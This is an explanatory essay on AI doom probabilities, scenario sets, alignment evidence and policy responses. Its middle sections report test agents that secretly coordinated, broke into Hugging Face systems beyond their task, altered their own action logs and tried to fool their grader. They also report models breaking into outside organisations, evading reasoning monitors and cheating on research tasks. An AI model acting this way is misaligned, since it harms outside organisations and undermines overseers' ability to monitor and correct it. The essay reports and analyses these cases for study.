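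One person who replied to Christiano did leave room for futures that fit no category. This person thought there was a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe through misuse and, if that didn't happen, a 40% chance that AI takes over before anyone solves alignment. Together these give 10% + 0.9 × 40%, or 46%, the same total Christiano reached from different estimates. The person then set aside 33% for futures that wouldn't fit this picture and scaled down the rest, leaving 31% for doom and 36% for a fine outcome. Depending on how the unexplained third turns out, the chance of doom could be anywhere between 31% and 64%. The person noticed that many of the numbers were similar to Christiano's and guessed that this mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are.

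### Equal odds from ignorance

Gunitsky objects that people who give probabilities of doom treat uncertainty as if it were risk. A lottery involves risk because anyone can work out the odds. Under uncertainty, there are no past cases from which to work out the odds, and no civilisation is known to have built a superintelligence. He accepts percentages as long as everyone understands that they express someone's confidence.

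The principle of indifference is the traditional way to assign probabilities when there is no evidence favoring any possibility. It gives each of *n* possibilities a probability of 1/*n*. This works for a die because its six faces are physically alike and everyone counts them the same way, but there is no such agreed way to divide up the future. Someone who divides it into good and bad gets 50% for bad, and someone who adds a neutral category gets 33%. The five-step scale from the surveys has two bad steps, which gives 40%. These estimates reflect equal ignorance and differ only because the possibilities are divided differently.

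A more detailed map of the scenarios doesn't solve the problem. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) maps three paths from the present to ten endings. In one, somebody uses AI in a way that ends the world. In another, which Borretti calls the Butlerian Jihad after the crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*, countries agree to stop building superintelligence. The third leads to a series of questions, starting with whether anyone builds superintelligence.

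Borretti doesn't give probabilities. The weights in this table come only from applying the principle of indifference to his map, first to the endings and then to the choices at each branch:

| Ending | What happens | Equal weight on endings | Equal weight at each branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse Doom | Someone ends the world with AI's help, perhaps by accident | 10% | 33.3% |
| Butlerian Jihad | Countries agree to stop | 10% | 33.3% |
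| Enduring Complementarity | No superintelligence; people still have work | 10% | 8.3% |
| Permanent Underclass | No superintelligence, but AI does almost all jobs | 10% | 8.3% |
| Classic Doom | A misaligned superintelligence destroys humanity | 10% | 4.2% |
| Orion's Arm | A misaligned superintelligence mostly leaves people alone | 10% | 4.2% |
| The Singleton | One superintelligence rules according to a system of values | 10% | 4.2% |
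| The World State | One superintelligence takes over the world for its operator | 10% | 1.4% |
| Power Concentration | A few superintelligences obey their operators | 10% | 1.4% |
| MAD World | Many superintelligences obey their operators | 10% | 1.4% |

The two doom endings have a combined probability of 20% if all endings are weighted equally, but 37.5% if the options at each branch are weighted equally. Under the second method, Misuse Doom gets 1/3 because it is one of three options at the first branch. Classic Doom requires three more branches with two options each, so it gets 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/24.

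Redrawing the map a little changes the result again, without adding any information about AI. Borretti describes two kinds of misuse disaster, a terrorist attack with an engineered disease and an accident at a legitimate laboratory. Drawing them as separate paths raises the total for doom to 27% by endings and 53% by branches. He also says an agreement to stop might fail and send the world back to the start. If it always failed, the branch method on the original map would give 56% for doom.

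The map can even seem to confirm that good and bad outcomes are equally likely. Someone who also counts Permanent Underclass, Power Concentration and MAD World as bad gets 50% by endings and about 49% by branches. The two methods agree only because of which endings this person counted as bad.

A 50% estimate based on ignorance should change easily with evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. Someone who knows the coin is fair still gives 50% for heads on the next toss, but someone who started by treating every possible bias as equally likely should now give 75%, since the standard rule adds one to the heads and two to the tosses, giving 9/12. We can't observe repeated trials of AI's future, but we have evidence about how training works and how fast AI is improving, so someone who started from ignorance should have moved by now. Anyone who has followed the subject for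 years and still says 50% should be able to explain which pieces of evidence cancel out.

### What scenario sets leave out

Some sets of scenarios look balanced because their authors wanted a balanced set. The clearest case is *Five Worlds of AI*, an essay by Barak and another computer scientist, Scott Aaronson. In one world, AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI has a limited impact for good or bad. The other four worlds form two pairs, each with a good and a bad version. In Futurama and AI-Dystopia, AI brings a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which helps most people in the first and gives governments and companies far more power over them in the second. Singularia and Paperclipalypse both have superintelligent AI, which acts as a benevolent god in the first and wipes people out in the second.

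Counting the five worlds gives 40% good, 40% bad and 20% neither. Aaronson and Barak reject that use of their list. They assign no probabilities, say they concentrated on extreme cases, and allow that humanity could end up in a mixture of worlds or move from one to another. They took the format from a 1995 paper on five possible worlds in the theory of computation. Those worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures that can't be true together, so exactly one of them is real. Percentages that sum to 100 make sense for that list but not for the five worlds of AI.

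Pairing the worlds also obscures disagreement about the odds within each pair. In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky argued that Paperclipalypse doesn't require an AI with one bizarre goal. An AI could have thousands of small desires, most of them easily satisfied, and destroy humanity because the remaining few called for all the matter in the nearby galaxies. Barak replied that people today can't think of any goal worth using up the whole Earth for, and that any intelligent system facing an uncertain future would have reason to preserve things it might need later. Yudkowsky's argument makes Singularia far less likely than Paperclipalypse, and Barak's narrows or reverses that gap, but the essay treats the worlds alike, giving each a name and a few paragraphs.

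The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that built its set from 512 combinations of factors, went further with the pairing. CFG's *The future of AI* tells five stories and gives each of them two endings. Each ending has its own title, such as "A bright winter" or "Loss of control", and in every story one is clearly better than the other:

| Scenario | Better ending | Worse ending |
|---|---|---|
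| Plateau | Progress stalls, and AI becomes a cheap, useful tool | Hackers strip the safeguards from a powerful downloadable model |
| Big AI | AI agents raise growth, and people can choose between suppliers | A few American companies can cripple Europe by leaving |
| Diplomacy | A treaty licenses advanced AI, and growth reaches 7% a year | The United States and China loosen their pause out of rivalry |
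| Arms race | The two countries step back from nuclear war into an uneasy truce | They fight over Taiwan, largely with automated weapons |
| Take-off | AI ends scarcity, and humanity stops to decide what future it wants | AI systems seize control, and by 2196 only 220 million people remain |

"Better" here only means better than the other ending of the same story, so having five endings in each column doesn't show that good and bad outcomes are equally likely. In the better ending of the arms race, people live under constant threat of war and governments have restricted most commercial uses of AI. The worse endings of Diplomacy and the arms race both stop before the crisis is resolved. None of the ten ends in human extinction, and only the last one clearly describes a permanent loss of control. The share of bad endings is five in ten if "bad" means the worse of two, or one in ten if it means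 a permanent disaster.

Like CFG's report, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, treats likelihoods as outside its scope. One principle behind its five scenarios is that they should balance risks and opportunities. For the 2023 version, the office combined the two extremes of each of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures and cut them to 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. A panel that votes for variety will probably pick some good futures and some bad ones, even if nearly all the likely futures are bad or nearly all are good.

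GO-Science also assumes that the British government does nothing in response to AI, because the scenarios are meant for testing policies. It adds that more positive futures are possible with the right intervention. Ministers are meant to use the scenarios to make some of the outcomes less likely, so the mix of good and bad outcomes isn't an estimate of their odds.

### Where a good future begins

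Most estimates of p(doom) concern extinction or AI takeover, and avoiding both is a fairly low standard for a good outcome. Aaronson and Barak point out that the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others, much as people now disagree about whether modern civilisation is a triumph over poverty or a system of entrenched inequality. A stricter standard lowers the odds of a good outcome even though the forecast stays the same.

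A future in which a handful of people rule everyone else would fall short of a stricter standard. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nonplus gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company total about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. nonplus calls the ranges wide and says the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

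Combining this 23% with a fairly hopeful view of alignment gives close to even odds. Someone who accepts the 23% and thinks there is a 70% chance that developers solve alignment gets 0.7 × 0.77, or about a 54% chance of avoiding both misaligned AI and rule by a tiny group. Some of the excluded futures might still be good. Borretti says that what happens under the World State depends on the character of the AI's operator. But few people would choose a good outcome that depends on the kindness of one ruler who can't be removed.

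The philosopher William MacAskill sets a still higher standard for a good outcome. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, he argues that humanity could survive and still achieve only a small part of what it could have. A rich and peaceful society might do something terrible without recognising it, as many earlier societies did with slavery. In the future the victims might be animals, or AI systems that can suffer. If a good future required getting four such moral questions right, with an independent 80% chance of each, the chance of getting all four right would be only about 41%. So someone who is quite hopeful about survival, and about each moral question separately, could still think a good future is less likely than not.

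This standard may be too strict for judging whether to be optimistic about AI. Every century so far would fail it, and most people would be glad of a future with much less poverty and disease even if it wasted most of its potential. MacAskill's argument supports estimating the survivors' future separately better than it supports the claim that such a future would be bad. Someone who says "50–50" could mean even odds of survival, or near-certain survival followed by even odds of something much better than the present.

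People with different values may separate good outcomes from bad ones by a different criterion, rather than a stricter one. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* criticises the assumption that human control of AI is good and loss of control is bad. Vinding worries most about futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale, which people could cause as well as machines. He cites Brian Tomasik, who gives only a 52% probability that AI under human control would lead to less suffering, on average, than AI outside it. Tomasik's figure is also close to even odds, but it compares human control with AI control and does not estimate which will happen. Someone who accepts it and cares mainly about suffering can infer little from a forecast of AI takeover about whether the future will be good or bad.

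### When even odds are worth taking

Suppose the world had to choose between building superintelligence, with a 50% chance of a good future and a 50% chance of extinction, and permanently doing without it. If extinction has a value of 0 and a future without superintelligence has a value of 1, building it has the higher expected value only if the good future is worth more than 2.

Maya thinks a good future with superintelligence would be ten times as valuable as a future without it, because many more people could live and their lives would be far better. For her, building it has an average value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, compared with 1 for not building it, so she takes the gamble. Tom cares mainly about people alive today and their children. He thinks new medicines and greater wealth would make their lives 50% better, so for him the gamble has an average value of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and he would rather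 not build it. If the bad outcome were a permanent tyranny that Maya considered as bad as the good future is good, her average would fall to 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, and she would refuse too.

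## Whether developers can make advanced AI do what people intend

The reviewer who put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6% gave present training methods a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophic misalignment. Yudkowsky and Soares think the chance is close to zero, which explains much of why they and the reviewer reach different conclusions. Both sides accept that today's models misbehave. Their main disagreement is whether faults will appear while developers can still correct them or stay hidden until the AI is strong enough to resist correction.

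If faults appear early, today's misbehaviour should be clumsy and connected to the task. Testers should find most of it, retraining should remove it, and each generation of models should behave better than the last. Barak adds that a company that watches its models throughout training should catch scheming before the models become good at hiding it.

Pessimists expect that if training rewards whatever scores well, models will learn about their graders as well as their tasks, and will get better at fooling the graders as they become more capable. They expect retraining to remove the behaviour that testers measure but leave its cause in place. They don't expect open rebellion yet, because today's models would lose.

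### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment, and switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks. Each agent had to use one specified weakness to break into a particular program and bring back a hidden code. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

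In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, reconstructed what happened next. On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note on a shared server asking other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents were exchanging messages on the server. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposedly isolated from one another.

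Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task without doing the task. But they had read a paper describing the test and believed the grader would inspect the record of their work and fail anyone who had got the code that way, so they set out to fool the grader. Most of those who attacked Hugging Face hoped to find out how the grader worked. About 700 took part, and between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production systems and copied four private collections of code. The inspection they feared didn't exist, so they could have got full marks by handing in the codes.

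Nobody had told these agents to work together. Some agreed to experiments likely to ruin their own test run because the others would learn from the result. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined the attack, and many wrote in their working notes that it was outside their task or wrong. One agent refused to take part, another wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and a third blocked a plan to email a real researcher for access. Between three and six considered telling a human what was happening, but none did. A separate study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so testing agents one at a time may miss some of the danger.

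At least 96 agents altered the record of their own actions. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments meant to help trick the automated grader. Agents often tried to evade automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

That last finding is less secure than the numbers on cooperation, which anyone with access to the messages can check by counting them. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which agreed the questions with them and could remove confidential information from what they published. There was far too much material for them to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to review it. They didn't notice the model lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have.

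OpenAI had several chances to stop the behaviour before it reached another company. The company missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' summary of its account in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving each other notes | Nobody is recorded as noticing |
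| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the notes, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continue |
| 27 June | A security alarm leads staff to agents using the notes during a hacking test | Staff on call decide that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the shared server | OpenAI takes it offline, then resumes tests on 7 July |
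| 11–13 July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the attack | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and starts containing the agents |

This fault appeared early, about two months before it hurt anyone outside OpenAI. No one corrected it because the people who saw parts of it didn't understand what they were seeing or didn't think it was serious enough to stop work.

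Training had also made the fault worse. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that it had been rewarding agents for cheating. One agent, asked to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original, accessed the stored original, copied it and scored well. In one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, which hid a sharp rise in the more serious kind.

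### Faults in other models

OpenAI's carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Far fewer systems were involved than at OpenAI, and the errors in the tests were Anthropic's own, but the models still broke into organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

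Developers rely heavily on reading models' working notes, and those notes are becoming less useful. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its own evaluations showed a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model's reasoning compared with earlier models (system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). OpenAI concluded that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based mostly on tests that instructed the model to try. OpenAI saw no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and found it less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

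The improvement in behaviour supports optimism, but a low rate of misbehaviour is less reassuring when the written reasoning that would reveal it is harder to use. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so a model can do more of its thinking without writing anything down. Several safety researchers, worried mainly about what other companies would do next, told Fortune (2026) that rivals were likely to copy the design and push it further, until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

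OpenAI then shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal* reported, according to Reuters, that the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what people had authorised. An optimist can point out that the tests caught the fault before the public got the model. It is still awkward that the model had this fault two months after the attack on Hugging Face had made it OpenAI's most visible problem. Mowshowitz's complaint that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, chases high marks from AI graders describes a similar but milder fault.

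### Evidence that developers can correct faults

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the best recent evidence against the pessimists. It tests whether AI agents can do the research needed to fix ten known faults, including deception, power seeking and telling users what they want to hear. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and got its code past a monitor that checked for forbidden shortcuts. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour, received a score, and tried again.

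The score is the share of the remaining room for improvement that a method uses up:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test has closed half of the gap to a perfect score (0.3 out of 0.6). Chen and colleagues used three to five tests per fault and combined the shares of the gap closed with a geometric mean, which for two tests is the square root of the two shares multiplied together. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 40% on another gives 60%, but closing none of the gap on the second gives zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by training the model to pass only one test.

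The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. The leading method for each fault also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, and the human researchers closed 20%.

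That comparison favors the AI. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing how it did, whereas the AI's result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore say it isn't a direct contest. The fixes may also have harmed the models' ability to follow instructions, which fell in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the check for lost ability was too coarse to rule out real damage of that size.

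A smaller experiment in the same study more directly addresses the worry that people will have to align systems smarter than the AI models helping them. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit covering all ten faults, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. The winning attempt used only about 2,400 examples. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was barely weaker than Opus 4.8, at 156 against 158 on the Epoch index, and the early version had already received some training in good behaviour. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a 20-point gap.

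The AI researchers also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), as confirmed by monitors. In most of these, the AIs reran the same method to get a lucky score, but in a few they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the results that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts.

The most important limit here is that this kind of research needs a test to improve on, and nobody has a test for a fault that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some faults may appear only when agents work for days. The attack on Hugging Face needed agents that ran for days on impossible tasks and could find one another. Half an hour of training against fixed tests would be unlikely to reveal that kind of behavior.

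Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. A company can check its own product only for the faults it knows how to look for, so the rating is weak evidence. It would be much stronger evidence if outside investigators with full access reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI's follow-up to the attack is somewhat better evidence, although OpenAI calls parts of it preliminary. It built a new test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls that ChatGPT's customers get. OpenAI also had a second model review a set of the attacking agents' records, and this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it checked. A monitor could therefore have detected the agents' behaviour, but no such monitor was running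 during the tests.

### One attack, two readings

An optimist would say that the agents were trying to pass an exam and had no plan of their own for the world. They wrote down what they were doing in plain words, and OpenAI had switched off protections that its customers' agents have. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious while it explored what it could do.

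This fits Barak's idea that present models fail in ways related to their task. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* came out on 13 July, the day Hugging Face shut out the last of the agents and before the public knew of the attack. The incident fits less well with his view that AI systems with different instructions won't join forces, since hundreds of agents with different tasks did. Barak could answer that the agents were all trying to pass, and that a monitor whose job is to catch cheats wouldn't share that goal. OpenAI's experiment with the reviewing model supports him. But some agents kept helping after they had given up on passing, so a shared goal of passing can't explain everything they did.

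A pessimist sees a system that learned from its training to value the grade over the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents hid things from the machine they thought would judge them. The pessimist argues that they would have tried just as hard to fool a person if they had expected one to judge them. This fear is reasonable but untested, and agents capable of deceiving people would not necessarily try to.

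The two sides still disagree after debating these incidents. In November, Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that superintelligence built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". The same TVW article cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks talk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and centralised control of AI is the bigger danger.

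Better evidence could move them. Before the investigation, METR had listed questions that a full inquiry into such an incident should answer. According to The Decoder, these included whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training had caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to answer any of them. OpenAI has since partly answered the training question, but outsiders haven't checked its answer.

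Several results would count against the optimists:

- Agents conceal their actions from people, without anyone having asked them to, and the concealment becomes more common in more capable models.
- OpenAI stops rewarding the behaviour it found, and the next models simply find a channel that nobody is watching.
- A reviewing model notices another model's attack and keeps quiet about it.

Other results would count against the pessimists. OpenAI could give its next models impossible tasks for days, with a way to contact one another and no sign that they were being tested. If nearly all of them reported that the task was impossible and stopped, the remedy would have addressed the underlying cause. One group of researchers could also secretly train a fault into a model and ask a second group to find it without a ready-made test. If the second group regularly succeeded as models became more capable,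 that would weaken the claim that dangerous faults stay hidden.

Most of these tests require people to see what a model is doing and why, so they will be harder to run if the model's working notes become unreadable.

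## Whether companies and governments will act in time

The reviewer's 2.6% estimate depends partly on a political guess that a near miss would have a 60% chance of frightening people into shutting down a misaligned AI. Optimists expect warnings to work roughly like this, while pessimists expect companies and countries to worry about the warning but continue because their rivals do. The attack on Hugging Face was a mild test of both views, since it alarmed the industry without injuring anyone.

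Whether companies and governments act in time depends on how soon something worse could happen. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. This is one executive's guess, but it gives a rough deadline for judging the pledges and laws of 2026.

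### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Suppose there are only two developers, Alpha and Beta, and each chooses whether to slow down or race. Each number is the value Alpha places on a result, and Beta's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Beta slows down | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Alpha races | 3 | 2 |

If Beta slows down, Alpha would rather slow down too, because it values safe technology more than a lead. If Beta races, Alpha would rather race than fall behind. Both companies would prefer that both slow down, but this happens only if they trust each other enough. If Alpha believes Beta will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* to Alpha on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is therefore better for Alpha only if *p* is above two-thirds.

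A slowdown is harder to coordinate with more rivals. If Alpha has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just too low if one company that keeps racing can spoil the arrangement.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a harsher game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best result is to race while the other slows down. Changing the 3 in the table to a 5 produces this game. Alpha then races whatever it believes about Beta, so trust no longer helps. A fine worth more than 1 for racing would make Alpha willing to slow down alongside Beta, and a fine worth more than 2 would make it slow down whatever Beta does.

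If companies are willing to slow down as long as their rivals do, outside inspectors who can confirm that everyone has slowed down might be enough. If each company would race even when its rivals slowed down, somebody has to be able to punish a company that races.

### What the companies have done

Statements from AI companies and their staff fit the first game. In July more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. They wanted the option in case it became necessary and weren't asking for an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei signed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. The signers said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive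 pressure".

Anthropic had already applied that reasoning to its own rules. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI has twice paused training on its own. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause, and the Associated Press reported that in September the company paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed American government websites. These pauses are the best evidence for the optimists, because OpenAI stopped despite being in a close race. But it also decided for itself when to start again, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks after the second pause.

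Amodei's September essay proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then seek an understanding with China. Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk replied "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding new abilities would reduce misuse, but it would not stop an AI from improving its successors inside the laboratory.

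Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have worked at Anthropic as evaluators since mid-October. They can make a promise to slow down more believable, which Alpha and Beta have no way to do. The evaluators check and report, but they cannot stop a training run.

On 30 November Anthropic went further, delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also said that newly trained models that advance the frontier may not help with research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants a law that makes every developer wait 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

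A fixed wait slows a fast development cycle much more than a slow one. Suppose AI eventually allowed a company to build a new model every 30 days, each helping to build the next. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 44 days, reducing the number of models from twelve a year to about eight. A wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it to three or four. As long as each generation takes many months, the 14-day rule delays Anthropic only slightly.

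Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is short by the standard he set in September, when he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks before it announced the delay, and Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

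Anthropic's shares rose about 5% that day despite the delay, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. One day of trading soon after a stock market listing is only mild evidence that caution need not be ruinous.

Some critics object to Amodei's role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself when Amodei's company is winning the race. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and that this makes others race too. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that big laboratories would respond to a disaster by asking for limits on everyone else. Their prediction doesn't quite fit Amodei's proposed law, which would bind Anthropic too.

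### What governments have done

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". On 4 December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* still described him as not sharing the industry's fears and insisting that nobody can put the brakes on AI. His refusal matters even for voluntary deals between companies, since Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

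On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which has very little effect on safety. It tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the order places no obligations on companies. The order started a 60-day process for drafting a new legal definition, but only Congress can put one into law.

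The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed the same day is more useful, though voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by their boards. The accord had no timetable for two months, until officials and the companies agreed on dates on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a committee of its board should have met to review compliance.

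These steps address the right problem, since the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. If the companies keep to the dates, the controls will exist before Amodei's deadline. But none of the listed commitments requires a company to stop training if a model fails an audit. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four ways for developers to pause when tests find dangerous abilities, from voluntary pauses to ones required by law. The accord doesn't yet include any of them. Arnold & Porter notes, though, that voluntary promises can gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

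Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If companies comply, Clayton's staff could learn of an incident like OpenAI's secret message board in time to intervene.

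Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not limit how fast they may train the next model.

Binding American rules will have to come from the new Congress, which convenes in January. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. 80,000 Hours thinks 60 votes are probably achievable but an override would be hard. It expects narrower measures, such as a duty to protect models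 from theft, to do better. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence outright is much further from passing.

The United States and China agreed in September to talk, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. That same month an American official told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid creating new international bodies that might hold back innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. China's *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The complaint has some basis, because the plan asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's supply of advanced chips, which to China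 looks more like locking in an American lead than a mutual slowdown.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Four researchers at MIRI think only a worldwide halt is acceptable. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months.

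The draft works by limiting computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training a model:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that amount.

To enforce this, governments would track down the world's existing AI chips and follow new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored site. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and then other efforts to disrupt their projects.

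The most controversial part of the proposal is a ban on some research. If algorithms keep getting about three times more efficient each year, a legal training run in five years would be as effective as one 243 times larger (3⁵) today. A limit on chips alone would therefore become useless, and eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the relevant skills, so inspectors could interview them and rely on whistleblowers.

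Tracking researchers and controlling chips, possibly for decades, would give governments a great deal of power. Le Pogam, who runs an AI video company, argues that even Amodei's much milder plan has a single point of failure in the regulator, because nobody has explained how to align the officials. His objection applies more strongly to a treaty whose governing council would start with two members, one of them an authoritarian state.

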